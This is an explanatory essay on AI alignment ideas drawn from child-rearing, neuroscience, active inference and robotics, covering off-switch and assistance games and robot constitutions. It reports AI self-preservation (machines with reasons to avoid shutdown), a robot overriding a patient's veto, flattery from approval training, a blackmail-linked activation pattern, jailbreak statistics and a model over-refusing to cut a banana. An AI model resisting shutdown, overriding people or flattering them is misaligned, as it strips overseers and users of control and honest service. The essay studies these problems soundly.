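Steven Byrnes, who studies the brain to find ways to make future AI safe, objects that an upbringing works only on a creature with the right inborn drives. Growing up in a loving family would do nothing for a rock, and it would do little more for a robot programmed only to learn chess. The robot would search the house for a chessboard and then play against itself for ten years, however much affection the family showed it. Children play with one another mostly because they want to, and their parents don't have to instill that desire.

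Byrnes considers two of these drives especially important. One, which he calls Approval Reward, makes other people's approval rewarding in itself, and the other rewards people through sympathy. In a comment on *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions*, he attributes sociopathy mainly to weakness in these two drives, and some sociopaths' desire for dominance to a separate drive. If he is right, a good home can't fully make up for a missing drive, and an AI without such drives could go through a perfect childhood and learn how caring people behave without coming to care itself.

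This is a serious problem for anyone who thinks a loving environment would be enough, but less of a problem for the roboticists, who mostly build the drives in. Balkenius and colleagues start with internal values and social emotions, and Hamburg and colleagues with prosocial goals. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner explicitly assume a socially motivated learner, so their caregiver's praise counts as reward from the start. Their experiment shows how a learner can keep values it was already disposed to accept, but not where that disposition comes from.

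Language models complicate the objection because they act in fairly human ways, though nobody programmed human drives into them. They learned to do so by predicting text from people who had those drives. Byrnes thinks such imitation differs from having the drive. A model trained only to predict would write "I'm hungry" where a person probably would, but a hunger signal of its own wouldn't affect what it wrote, because the signal wouldn't help it predict anyone's words. This is a good reason to doubt that Aydin and colleagues' "I" would care about its grandfather. It applies less clearly to models that labs have also trained on human approval, because something like Byrnes's first drive served as a training signal for them. One result of that training was flattery. Byrnes doesn't claim that building Approval Reward into AI would solve alignment.

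### Letting go

Parents normally want their children to stop needing them. Gopnik counts children's ability to reject what they were taught as part of a caregiver's success, since each generation meets a somewhat different world. Balkenius and colleagues look forward to robots with nearly the same moral standing as people. The labs, however, want AI systems to remain under human oversight, at least for now. Anthropic's constitution puts oversight first for the current period, even where Claude is confident in its own reasoning, much as parents of small children keep the last word for a time.

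Rong and Kleiman-Weiner offer a way to think about when that time should end. A learner is ready for independence when one more piece of feedback would bring less benefit than it costs:

dB/dn < dC/dn

Here n is the amount of feedback so far, B the benefit of having an accurate internal model, and C the cost to caregiver and learner. In a human family, C rises quickly because parents have other work and children need to start their own lives. An AI developer can run millions of copies of one model, so correcting a single mistaken value improves the behaviour of all of them, and the developer needs to give the feedback only once. By this reasoning, an AI should have a much longer childhood than a person.

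Raising AI systems like children also assumes that the caregiver's values are worth having. Children can correct their parents' mistakes because they grow up and disagree, and a society with many families has many chances for this to happen. If Aydin and colleagues succeeded in making a model's first values nearly impossible to remove, neither the model nor its makers could easily correct mistakes in those values.

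## What neuroscientists propose: brain data, reward circuits and active inference

A good upbringing works only on a creature with suitable inborn drives, and in people those drives come from circuits in the brain. Some neuroscientists want to find which features of the brain make animals cooperative and cautious, and then copy those features into machines. Others start from active inference, the theory behind Hamburg and colleagues' simulated rat. They hope machines built on it will act cautiously and come to share people's goals.

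### Eight ways to learn from the brain

*NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024) assesses eight ways neuroscience might make AI safer. It is mainly for neuroscientists and funders of safety research. Jan Leike, who had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic that year to work on alignment, commented on an early version.

| Path | Verdict of Mineault and colleagues |
|---|---|
| Model the senses and copy what makes them robust | Feasible in laboratory animals, speculative for people; a narrow direct benefit so far |
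| Simulate whole animals from recordings of brain and behaviour | Considerable progress likely; value for safety hard to judge |
| Simulate a brain neuron by neuron | Perhaps the most direct route to human-like AI, but too much about neurons is still unmeasured |
| Build AI from modules that mirror human thinking | Large possible benefit; needs costly data, computing and software |
| Train AI on brain recordings | Helps vision models; must still prove better value than data on behaviour |
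| Take AI through the stages of evolution | Several benefits expected, none yet demonstrated |
| Work out what the brain optimises | Promising, but current data can't separate rival answers |
| Use neuroscience methods to read AI models | A rich source of ideas, many of which AI researchers may already have absorbed |

Some neuroscientists propose copying animal senses because artificial vision makes mistakes that animal vision doesn't. A change to a picture too slight for a person to notice can make a program label a chihuahua as a microwave. Researchers can train a network to predict how an animal's neurons respond to pictures, then use the network to study what makes the animal's vision reliable.

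Mineault and colleagues tested whether a student network could acquire such reliability from a teacher. They used a toy dataset of digits, and the teacher was an attack-resistant artificial network standing in for the brain. With standard training, the student classified 45% of doctored inputs correctly. Also training it to match the teacher's internal responses raised this to 62%. But adversarial training, in which a network is trained on doctored inputs, reached 68%, and combining the two methods added at most one percentage point. In a second test, on photographs, enough noise in the teacher's responses removed the benefit, and real brain recordings are noisy. Mineault and colleagues add that most published work compares brain-trained networks with unprotected ones, which makes the brain data look more useful than it is.

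Brain recordings might help more with values than with vision. RLHF uses only the answer a rater chose, whereas a recording might contain traces of how the rater reached that choice, or of a reaction the rater would never report. Mineault and colleagues suggest moral judgement, trust and sycophancy as targets. The one attempt they cite trained language models on brain scans of people making moral decisions and found no effect, possibly because there was too little data.

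Researchers also have to weigh brain recordings against evidence that is easier to collect, such as speech and other behaviour. Speech carries about 39 bits of information a second, and one estimate puts many other kinds of behaviour at no more than 10. The best implanted electrodes in the roadmap's survey extract about 13 bits a second when decoding speech, and brain scanners extract about 7 when decoding text. Li and colleagues have since used only crowd-sourced moral judgements to make language models group actions somewhat more as people do, so it isn't obvious that this requires brain scans.

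Simulating a whole human brain would avoid having to decide which features matter. The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested that such a simulation would be easier to understand than other advanced AI and would inherit human motives. Mineault and colleagues reply that it would also inherit aggression and a desire for power, and that people might not understand a mind running much faster than their own. They estimate that mapping one human brain with electron microscopes would cost $20 trillion to $59 trillion at current prices. Simulating an animal from recordings of its behaviour and neurons is much cheaper. Researchers have already trained a virtual rat to imitate real ones, and activity in its artificial network resembled activity in the rats' movement circuits. Nobody knows whether that kind of resemblance makes a system safer.

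In the roadmap, a team of cognitive scientists proposes building AI from separate modules, such as memory, perception and decision-making, which people could inspect one at a time. They would train the system on human behaviour in many tasks so that it picks up assumptions people start with, for instance that a ball still exists when it rolls behind a sofa. They wanted tasks on which people far outperform AI, such as the ARC visual puzzles. Within weeks of the roadmap's release, OpenAI's o3 model passed 85% on the original ARC puzzles, which weakens the case for copying human thinking because people do better. The argument that separate modules are easier to check doesn't depend on people outperforming AI.

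Anthony Zador, who wrote the part on evolution, wants AI to master movement and perception first, then competition and cooperation, and language last. He illustrates the benefit with a search through 20 yes-or-no choices, which have 2²⁰, or about a million, possible combinations. Four known waypoints would split the search into five stages of 2⁴ = 16 combinations each, or 80 in all. This saves work only if researchers know the waypoints and can recognise when a machine has reached them, which is much harder for stages of evolution than for points on a diagram.

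Zador hopes people can domesticate the resulting AI, as they domesticated dogs, because it will share basic social machinery with humans. But his curriculum includes hunting and rivalry, and Heylighen expects AI to become dangerous if it competes as animals do. Zador would train the machines mostly by ordinary optimisation, without breeding the winners, but a machine can still learn to fight if its training includes fighting.

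To infer what the brain optimises, researchers train networks on different tasks and check which network's activity best predicts brain activity. The results have been discouraging. Scores on a leading set of visual tests have hardly moved in six years. In one language study, two networks, one trained to predict the next word and the other to translate German into English, were equally good at predicting the brain activity of people who spoke only English. Their brains were not translating German, so a good match is weak evidence of what the brain optimises.

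Speed is a problem for nearly all of these paths. The number of neurons that electrodes can record at once doubles about every 5.2 years, while the computing power used for AI doubles every 6 to 10 months. At those rates, AI computing power grows 75-fold to 1,350-fold in the time it takes the number of recorded neurons to double.

### A learning part and a steering part

Steven Byrnes, who argued that a loving home can't supply missing drives, thinks most of these researchers study the wrong part of the brain. His *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* (revised January 2026) divides the brain into two subsystems. The learning subsystem, which includes the cortex and makes up more than 90% of the brain, produces useless output at first and improves with experience. The steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains instincts that the genome specifies and sends reward signals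 that train the learning subsystem.

This would explain how similar learning machinery can produce very different animals. A squirrel's brainstem might reward burying nuts, while a person's might reward gaining social status. Likewise, the same algorithm can learn chess or Go, depending on what earns it reward. In announcing a new version of the series, Byrnes traces all human desires, even those for compassion and justice, directly or indirectly to this inborn reward function.

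The steering part can't directly use what the learning part has learned. Mice have an inborn circuit that makes them run from an expanding dark shape overhead, which is often a bird. Evolution couldn't have connected that circuit to the mouse's learned idea of a bird, because that idea forms in different neurons in each mouse. The brainstem therefore needs its own crude detectors.

Kindness is harder to explain than fear of birds. A person can feel sorry for a friend who has lost a job, but no simple detector recognises unemployment, so an inborn circuit must somehow become linked to a learned concept. AI developers face much the same problem when they want a machine to care about people's welfare, because the machine learns its own representation of welfare and the developers can't know in advance where that representation will be. If Byrnes's picture of the brain is right, evolution produced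 at least a partial solution, which is a good reason to look for it.

Byrnes sorts the drives that could go into a steering subsystem by whether intelligence needs them. Some, such as curiosity, may be necessary early in learning. Social instincts, including those behind guilt and love, aren't necessary, and his evidence is that some sociopaths understand the world well without the usual set. Programmers could also add drives that no animal has, such as a desire to increase a company's bank balance. He therefore expects brain-like AI to have inhuman and dangerous motives unless people work out how social instincts function and persuade developers to include them. Developers can't yet give the machine a drive to do what its supervisor wants instead, because nobody knows how to write one.

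Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* praises this account as a "remarkable synthesis" of the research, though the article's author had been arguing for something similar since 2016. Byrnes's warning applies most directly to a future AI that learns as the brain does, largely from reward, but it becomes more relevant to language models as developers rely more on reinforcement learning.

### Mapping the reward circuits

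In *Mapping the Brain for Alignment*, Marblestone and Payne want the United States government to pay for a map of the circuits that Byrnes considers most important. They note that nobody has fully mapped the reward circuitry of any mammal. They think RLHF shapes a model's outward behaviour but seems to leave its internal drives unchanged, and they compare the result to a sociopath who pretends to cooperate. Mammals, by contrast, have several reward signals that sometimes compete, which may keep any one impulse from taking over.

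The plan would cost $150 million over five years, a third of it for equipment. It would produce connectomes, or complete wiring diagrams, of five brains. Two would come from laboratory mice, one male and one female. The others would come from a prairie vole, which forms lasting pairs, a tree shrew, which is highly territorial, and a naked mole-rat, which lives in unusually cooperative colonies. The first complete mouse map would be ready after two years. At a public event in the fourth year, alignment researchers would be invited to search the maps for steering circuits.

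The main expense in earlier projects was proofreading, since software makes mistakes when it traces a neuron through thousands of images. Correcting the map of an adult fruit fly's brain took 33 person-years. Marblestone and Payne hope to remove most of that work with molecular barcodes, which mark each cell with its own combination of labels so that software can tell neighbouring fibres apart. They think a mouse map could soon cost about $30 million instead of a billion. Both have a stake in the technique, because Payne heads E11 Bio, a non-profit start-up that develops it, and Marblestone co-founded Convergent Research, the organisation behind E11 Bio. In the roadmap they co-wrote with Mineault, they say more cautiously that it remains to be seen whether barcodes can eliminate the proofreading bottleneck.

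To make AI safer with a finished map, researchers would still have to work out what each circuit computes, express that as a reward function, and show that a machine trained on it behaves well. A wiring diagram mostly shows which cells connect, not how strongly, and Mineault and colleagues note that the strengths sometimes matter more. In 1986, researchers published the wiring of a worm with about 300 neurons, and researchers are still trying to simulate the animal. Some of the worm's signals also travel outside the wiring. If researchers mapped only one vole and one mole-rat, they would find it hard to tell differences between the species from differences between the individuals.

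Studies of songbirds suggest what successful alignment might look like. A young bird memorises its tutor's song and then practises. Its dopamine neurons become more active when a note comes out better than expected and less active when it comes out worse. Researchers have traced some of the path by which the memory of the song reaches these neurons. So an ancient reward circuit can help a bird meet a standard it learned from its tutor, which is close to what alignment researchers want from a machine. But the bird can compare its song with the memorised one note by note, and there is no equally exact example of good conduct for judging a machine's behaviour.

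### Whether people are a safe model

All of this copying assumes that people are a good model for a safe machine. Mineault and colleagues accept that people wage war, favour their own group and are easy to manipulate. They would therefore copy only selected features, such as robust perception and the ability to cooperate. This depends on separating good features from bad ones, but a feature such as cognitive empathy can be used equally well to care for people or to swindle them.

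Baldi and Segerie, a computer scientist in California and an AI safety researcher in Paris, object more bluntly that human intelligence "is not safe", citing wars, genocides and school shootings. In their account, a series of defences keeps people mostly in check, from inborn empathy and parental example, through moral rules, laws and watchful neighbours, to the police. Neither nature nor nurture has entirely solved the problem, and they suggest that perhaps it shouldn't be entirely solved, because people may need to be able to fight.

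If they're right, a machine with a perfect copy of human social instincts would have only the first of these defences, and it might weaken the others. Police can arrest a violent man partly because he is one person and about as strong as they are, but an AI can make exact copies of itself that share what they learn. Baldi and Segerie are moderately hopeful and conclude that engineers should be able to do at least as well with built-in empathy as evolution did, but that may not be good enough for a system with much more power than any person.

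In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes replies that if people are capable of actions that lead to a good future, then a sufficiently human-like AI probably is too, and if people aren't, everyone is doomed anyway. That makes human drives a sensible place to start, but it doesn't show how likely a good outcome is, since a person capable of kindness may still misuse power. He also says the practical question of what code would produce good social motives is unsolved.

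### Expected free energy

Active inference treats an agent as something that predicts what it will observe and acts to make its preferred predictions come true. The agent's model of the world represents its preferences as probabilities, so outcomes it strongly prefers have high probabilities. This approach doesn't require a list of the brain's drives.

*Active inference* (2019) presents this as a way to avoid the difficulty of specifying rewards. It asks whether an agent in charge of a thermostat should earn reward for turning on the heating only in winter, and cites Dario Amodei and colleagues' 2016 list of safety problems. In active inference, whether warmth is good depends on the agent's preferences, not on a signal from its surroundings. But a designer can choose the wrong preferences, just as they can choose the wrong reward.

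The agent chooses the action with the lowest expected free energy, G. In words, this is the expected cost of unpreferred outcomes minus the expected information gain:

G(a) = Σ Q(o|a) × (−ln P(o)) − I(a)

Here a is an action and o is something the agent might observe. Q(o|a) is how likely the agent thinks o is after the action, P(o) is the probability that expresses its preference for o, and Σ means adding up over all possible observations. The logarithm gives a strongly preferred observation a small penalty and a strongly unpreferred one a large penalty. I(a) is the agent's uncertainty about the hidden facts before it observes anything, minus its average uncertainty afterwards.

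Suppose Lena, the robot nurse, assigns even odds to whether Mrs M. has already taken today's pill. She can silently leave another pill by the bed or ask. If she leaves the pill, the room stays quiet and she learns nothing. If she asks, Mrs M. truthfully answers yes or no. Lena's designers have given her a preference of 0.4 for a quiet room and 0.3 for each answer.

| Action | Expected cost | Information gain | G |
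|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the pill | −ln 0.4 = 0.92 | 0 | 0.92 |
| Ask first | −ln 0.3 = 1.20 | ln 2 = 0.69 | 0.51 |

Lena would leave the pill if she ignored the information she could gain, but that information makes asking the better choice. If she were 99% sure of the answer, the information gain would drop to about 0.06 and G for asking would rise to 1.15, so she wouldn't ask Mrs M. This is attractive because Lena asks only when she has something to learn.

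Reinforcement learners can be curious too, since engineers often give them a bonus for exploring. *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents* (2026) says the difference is that such bonuses are usually added as separate components, whereas active inference combines goals and curiosity in one objective. The paper recommends active inference for robots in changing surroundings but acknowledges that conventional methods work well in stable, narrow ones.

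Some supporters think the formula also makes agents safe. *Possible Principles for Aligned Structure Learning Agents* (2024) states that expected free energy "prescribes cautious behavior". *Active Inference as a Model of Agency* (2024) divides the same quantity into risk (how far the expected results are from the preferred ones) and ambiguity (how little the agent's observations would reveal about the true situation). An agent that keeps both low will tend to avoid gambles and unclear situations.

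How cautious it is depends on the preferences the designers choose, though. If Lena's designers had given the quiet room a preference of 0.6 and each answer 0.2, G would be 0.51 for leaving the pill and 0.92 for asking. She would then leave the pill and risk a double dose rather than ask. If she planned further ahead, she would take the double dose into account, but her preferences would still determine how much it counted. Suppose a risky action has a 1% chance of killing a patient and is otherwise better than the safe one by 1 unit of G. For Lena to choose the safe action, the penalty for a death must be about 100 units larger than for an ordinary outcome. Penalties are negative natural logarithms of preferences, so the death would need a preference roughly 10⁴³ times smaller, a number few designers would arrive at by intuition.

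The information term also doesn't distinguish between ethical and unethical ways of learning something. Lena could also find out about the pill by reading Mrs M.'s diary or searching her drawers, and the information gain in the formula would be the same.

### Whether shared models lead to shared goals

Karl Friston, the neuroscientist who developed active inference, and his colleagues have proposed a way to align many agents at once. *Designing Ecosystems of Intelligence from First Principles* (2022) describes networks of people and machines that would work together because they share parts of the same generative model, the model an agent uses to predict its observations. Giovanni Pezzulo, Thomas Parr and Friston returned to the idea in 2025.

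The proposal makes sense within the theory because an agent's preferences are part of its model. Two people carrying a sofa both expect it to end up in the living room, and each lifts and turns to make that happen, without needing orders from the other. A robot with the same model, including the same expectation about where the sofa should go, would help carry it. *Possible Principles for Aligned Structure Learning Agents* also relies on preferences being part of the model, since an agent that learns how other agents model the world can then learn what they want.

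An agent can learn what someone wants without wanting it too, however, and even agents with identical models, including identical preferences, can end up in conflict. If two copies of Lena both prefer to observe "my battery is full" and the ward has one charger, they agree about the world and about what is desirable, but only one can have the charger. Their shared model may even make the conflict worse, because each can predict the other's next move.

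Designers could avoid this by giving both robots the preference "every robot on the ward has enough charge", and the robots would then take turns. But the cooperation would come from the preference's content, and choosing preferences that take proper account of everyone is the alignment problem the labs already have. A shared model of the world does help agents with compatible aims coordinate, and it should reduce accidents caused by misunderstanding.

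The mathematics also doesn't prevent instrumental convergence, the tendency of agents with different goals to seek the same means. A designer can turn any reward over outcomes, r(o), into a set of preferences by making P(o) proportional to exp(r(o)). Then −ln P(o) is the reward with its sign reversed, plus a constant, so an agent that minimises the expected value of −ln P(o) also maximises expected reward. If a machine rewarded for making paperclips is redesigned to expect to see paperclips, it still has the same reasons to gather metal and stay switched on. The information term gives it another reason to stay on, because it can't learn anything while switched off.

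Friston and colleagues define intelligence as the capacity of systems "to generate evidence for their own existence", which should worry the labs further. Living things do this by, for example, eating and staying warm. If engineers built a powerful machine to that definition without any other constraint, it would have a reason to prevent its own shutdown, because being shut down would end the evidence.

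Bo Wen's 2025 framework for safer AGI addresses some of these worries by combining active inference with language models. The system would store its beliefs separately from its preferences, both in ordinary language, so that people could read and correct them. It would consist of a hierarchy of smaller agents, with higher levels passing safety limits down to lower ones, and a limit on how much thinking it does. Wen describes the architecture and plans experiments on ARC puzzles, but reports no results. It remains to be tested whether the system's behaviour depends on the written beliefs. Baldi and Segerie point out that language models can give explanations that don't match how they reached an answer. A separate list of preferences is useful for oversight only if the system acts on it.

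### What the labs borrow from neuroscience

The labs have adopted few of these ideas as a theory of values, but they have borrowed much more from neuroscientists' methods for studying the brain. Mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what computations a network performs, resembles brain research closely enough that leaders of the field have called it the neuroscience of artificial networks.

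Early work on image-recognising networks followed a routine familiar from studies of the visual cortex. Researchers looked for the picture that made an artificial neuron respond most, then varied the picture a little at a time. They found neurons that responded to curves at particular angles. They checked their explanation by building a circuit with connections set by hand, which reproduced the main findings.

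Single neurons turned out to be a poor unit for analyzing language models, because most of them respond to several unrelated things. Estimates of the share of neurons with one clear meaning range from 0 to 35%. Researchers therefore began looking for patterns across many neurons, as neuroscientists had done before them. A common tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks the model's activity down into patterns, only a few of which are active at a time. It is closely related to sparse coding, a method neuroscientists developed to explain vision.

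To test whether a pattern they have found in a model affects its behaviour, researchers change the pattern, much as a neuroscientist stimulates part of a brain and watches what the animal does. In 2024 Anthropic strengthened a pattern for the Golden Gate Bridge in a version of Claude, and the model kept steering conversations towards the bridge.

In the 2025 Anthropic study *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Jack Lindsey and colleagues traced longer chains of steps. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, and it answered Austin. They found that a pattern for Texas became active inside the model between the question and the answer. When they replaced it with the pattern for California, the model answered Sacramento. This is strong evidence that the model worked out the state as a separate step instead of recalling a memorised phrase. The method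 gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

Anthropic found a "desperation" pattern that made Claude more likely to blackmail someone, which shows why the labs want such tools. Behavioural tests can catch only the misconduct that testers think to provoke, whereas a warning pattern might appear before a model does anything wrong. Unlike brain scientists, the labs can also record every artificial neuron without noise, repeat an experiment exactly and undo any change. Mineault and colleagues expect neuroscience to benefit in turn from methods developed for AI models, though researchers have done little to explore this.

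Lab researchers can use these methods without accepting Byrnes's or Friston's views on where values come from. A pattern in a network can help them predict that a model is about to deceive someone, whether or not the model has needs, a body or anything like a hypothalamus. But they still have to decide what the model should value, because methods for reading a network can't determine that.

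## How roboticists align machines that act in the physical world

Many roboticists leave the choice of values to the person the robot is helping. The robot has to work out what that person wants and do it without hurting anybody. Newman (2024), in *Assistive value alignment using in-situ naturalistic human behaviors*, studied robots that help with chores such as loading a dishwasher, where people's preferences are almost endless. Li, Jiao and colleagues (2025), in *In-situ Value-aligned Human-Robot Interactions with Physical Constraints*, add that a household robot must reconcile such preferences with physical limits. These engineers don't ask whether a robot could have values of its own, because their work doesn't require it to have any.

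### Assistance games

Inverse reinforcement learning infers what people want by finding a reward that would explain their behaviour. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, pointed out two flaws. A robot that watches someone make coffee every morning could adopt that person's reward as its own, but "we don't want the robot to want coffee". The method also assumes that people act as efficiently as they can, but someone who wants the robot's help would slow down, explain the steps and show it where the spare coffee is.

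They proposed a game, now usually called an assistance game, in which the robot's fixed objective is to maximise the person's reward without knowing at first what that reward is. At each step both players receive the same amount:

R(s, aH, aR; θ)

Here s is the situation, aH and aR are the person's and the robot's actions, and θ is what the person wants, which only the person knows. The robot starts with a probability for each possible θ and revises these probabilities as it watches the person act.

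In one example, a person and a robot make office supplies. The person first makes two items, and the robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. Suppose the person values a paperclip at 0.52 and a staple at 0.48. Working alone, the person would make two paperclips, worth 1.04. A robot that saw this and inferred that the person preferred paperclips would make 90 more, worth 46.8. If the person instead makes one of each, worth 1, the robot can infer that the person likes both about equally and make 50 of each, worth 50. The total rises from about 47.8 to 51 because the person gave up 0.04 to teach the robot their preferences.

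Roboticists working on alignment borrow directly from cognitive science. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (2017) solves assistance games using models of how people teach and how learners interpret a teacher. In a cooking game in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), the person sometimes waits instead of picking an ingredient, because picking one could mislead the robot about the recipe.

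Assistance games attribute misalignment entirely to the robot's lack of information, which is a bigger weakness for today's AI than it was in 2016. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues wrote that designers who knew the right reward function could program it in. That is true of a planning program that takes its objective from its designers, but a neural network may not learn the objective its designers intended. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues raise another objection, that the robot learns values only implicitly. It might learn that a patient wants the door shut without representing the reason, such as privacy, quiet or warmth, and then do the wrong thing in a room with no door.

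### When a robot should let someone switch it off

In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) asked when a robot would leave its off switch enabled. Their robot can act immediately, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait for a person to allow the plan or switch the robot off.

Suppose Lena, the robot nurse, is about to lift Mrs M. from her chair into bed. With probability 0.6, Mrs M. wants to lie down and the lift is worth +10 to her. With probability 0.4, her hip is sore and the lift is worth −20.

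| Lena's choice | Lift would help (0.6) | Lift would hurt (0.4) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lift at once | +10 | −20 | −2 |
| Switch herself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Let Mrs M. decide | +10 | 0 | 6 |

Letting Mrs M. decide is best because she knows whether her hip hurts, so she stops only the lifts that would harm her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that waiting for the decision of any person who always judges correctly is never worse than the alternatives, and is better if the robot thinks the action could help or harm.

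The result depends on Mrs M. judging correctly. If she gives the wrong answer a fraction e of the time, whether or not the lift would help, letting her decide is worth 6 − 14e. Once she is wrong more than 43% of the time, Lena would do better to switch herself off. If Lena were 90% sure that the lift would help, lifting at once would be worth 7 and letting Mrs M. decide would be worth 9 − 11e, so ignoring Mrs M. would be better if she were wrong just over 18% of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept this consequence. They argue, for example, that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't let the child switch it off.

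The conclusion is sensible for toddlers but worrying for patients. In this game, Mrs M.'s veto matters only for the information it gives the robot, so a confident robot that rates her judgement as poor would override her. Respect for her right to refuse would need a separate rule, as it would in robots built to feel empathy.

A robot can also be too uncertain. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) notes that such a robot would keep deferring to people and be too inefficient to be useful. This problem doesn't show up in the original game because there is no penalty for waiting for an answer.

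### Robots that explain themselves

In an assistance game, the robot learns about the person. Yuan, Gao and colleagues (*In situ bidirectional human-robot value alignment*, 2022) also measured what the person learns about the robot. They designed a browser game in which a player commands three simulated scouts crossing a dangerous map of 20 by 20 squares. The scouts' goals are to save time, investigate suspicious devices, explore and collect resources. The experimenters gave each player a set of weights for these goals and hid the weights from the scouts, which began by weighting all four goals equally.

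In each round, every scout proposed a route and the player accepted or rejected it. If the player accepted a route towards a suspicious device, the scouts gave more weight to investigating devices. They also treated the player's answers as deliberate teaching, so they drew inferences from why the player had chosen that combination of answers over others.

The main analysis covered 135 students, 45 in each of three groups. One group saw only the proposed routes, the second also saw a one-sentence reason for each, and the third saw a fuller explanation that included costs and how the scouts' weights were changing. After about 16 rounds, the correlation between the scouts' ranking of the goals and the true ranking was 0.2 in the first group, 0.4 in the second and 0.5 in the third. Ignoring ties, this means the scouts put about 60%, 70% and 75% of pairs of goals in the right order, compared with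 50% for guessing.

The scouts didn't learn significantly more with the fuller explanations than with the short ones, but the fuller explanations helped the students judge what the scouts were trying to do. Students who saw no explanations got no better at judging this during the game. So people may learn little about a robot's priorities by watching it act, which is a good reason to make robots explain themselves.

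The experiment is far from aligning a robot with anyone's values, because the students were conveying weights that the experimenters had assigned and the scouts had only four numbers to learn. Yuan and colleagues also removed 13 of 148 participants as statistical outliers. "Bidirectional" means that each side learns about the other's priorities, so the method doesn't address whether the player's priorities are good.

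Better alignment didn't increase trust either. The three groups trusted the scouts about equally, perhaps because the scouts always reached their destination. *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (2024) found that people trusted a robot more if it adapted to their priorities in high-risk situations, which fits that explanation.

### Written rules for robots

Isaac Asimov's fictional robots had to avoid harming people, obey orders and protect themselves, in that order. When asked about these laws in 2009, roboticists objected that nobody knew how to program a robot with rules written in English. Language models have removed that obstacle. In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) took the labs' method of guiding a model with written principles and applied it to robots at Google DeepMind.

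Roboticists study what they call semantic safety, the many common-sense precautions that a collision detector can't handle. For example, a robot shouldn't put a soft toy on a hot stove or serve peanuts to someone who is allergic to them, even if its arm never touches anyone.

To test this, they built a benchmark called ASIMOV. For one part, a model was given photographs of ordinary homes and offices and suggested a dangerous addition, such as a small child beside the robot. A second model edited the picture, and the first then generated good and bad instructions for the scene. For another part, a model generated everyday scenarios, such as slicing carrots without a guard, from records of 338,265 injuries treated in American hospitals in 2023. People voted on which instructions in the test set were undesirable.

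The same process produced rules, such as never pointing a running chainsaw at a living being. A model then looked for situations where a rule would give the wrong result and amended the rule. For example, Asimov's ban on injuring people might stop a robot from performing life-saving surgery, so the amended rule is to minimise harm.

The researchers compared 339 constitutions by putting each in Gemini 1.5 Pro's prompt and measuring how often the model's verdicts matched people's. They also ran an adversarial test in which the prompt told the model to treat good as bad but still obey its constitution.

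| Constitution | Normal | Adversarial | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.6% | 33.6% | 58.6% |
| Asimov's three laws | 85.1% | 65.1% | 75.1% |
| Two lines about a "good person", amended once | 88.8% | 61.3% | 75.1% |
| 128 generated rules, amended ten times | 87.7% | 80.9% | 84.3% |

The headline result of 84.3% is an average of the two tests, so it shouldn't be compared with the 83.6% the model scored without a constitution in the normal test. In the normal test, the long constitution added about four points, and the two lines about a good person added slightly more. Long constitutions mainly help when something has corrupted the model's judgement. A model that has good and bad reversed can't use the instruction "act like a good person", but it can easily apply a rule against leaving a fenced area, which requires no sense of right and wrong. The tests also favour constitutions somewhat,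 because the model had to answer a vaguer question when it had none.

These tests mostly check whether a model recognises a bad instruction, not how a robot moves. In a live demonstration, the model rightly rejected using a knife on a hand, but it also rejected cutting a banana because its rules protected fragile items. Sermanet and colleagues conclude that interpreting rules requires common sense. They don't intend their constitutions for robots that need safety guarantees.

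A robot must also stay within the physical limits of its own body. ASIMOV-2.0, an upgraded benchmark from 2025, tests whether models follow limits on a particular robot's force and reach. *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing robots, reports that every leading model tested broke at least 30% of the constraints when it had to account for the robot's limits, physics and images together. The models included GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1, all since surpassed by newer models.

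*Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026) describes a newer Google DeepMind model for physical reasoning. It is built on Gemini 3.5 Flash, a general model whose flaws could carry over to robots. According to IT Brief UK, the company called it its safest robotics model so far on the upgraded benchmark. On 10 November, *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) announced a successor that the company says improves dexterity, reliability and safety.

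EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Releases Benchmark for Robotics Jailbreak Resistance* (2026) reports that Gemini 4 Argon, a general model, resisted 99.5% of attempts to talk it into misuse. If each attempt has an independent 0.5% chance of success, someone who tries 200 times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The robotics model completed 96% of picking and packing tasks in a factory trial, which measures competence, not safety.

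### Preferences about movement

In *Humanoid Factors*, Liu, Sadikoglu and colleagues (2026) propose training humanoid robots in the same stages that labs use for language models, ending with RLHF or a similar method. People would compare two ways of handing over a cup instead of two answers. From these comparisons, the robot would learn what speed, force, distance and timing people find comfortable, which are easier to recognise than to write down.

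This is a natural use of preference learning, since comfort is largely a matter of preference. But a rater watching a video can't feel how hard the robot is gripping, so training could produce robots that look gentle, just as it has produced chatbots that flatter. Liu and colleagues would add limits on force, speed and distance that the robot could never exceed, even when ordered to. Their one experiment tests a controller that copies human demonstrations, so it doesn't show whether the preference training works.

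They also complain that robot safety "largely stops at physical safety such as collision avoidance", and want it to include privacy, dignity and social behaviour. For example, a humanoid with a camera in a shared home could reveal one resident's secrets to another without physically harming anyone.

### What changes when a machine has a body

A robot that drops someone and breaks their hip can't undo the injury the way a chatbot can replace a bad answer. Engineers therefore can't safely let robots learn by making their worst mistakes. Sermanet and colleagues generated pictures of dangerous scenes partly because staging them would be too risky.

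Physical action also complicates the off switch. In the game, stopping is always worth 0. That is reasonable before Lena starts to lift Mrs M., but if Lena loses power halfway through, Mrs M. may fall. A lifting robot needs a safe way to stop at every point in the movement, such as lowering the patient slowly, and the simple game doesn't model this.

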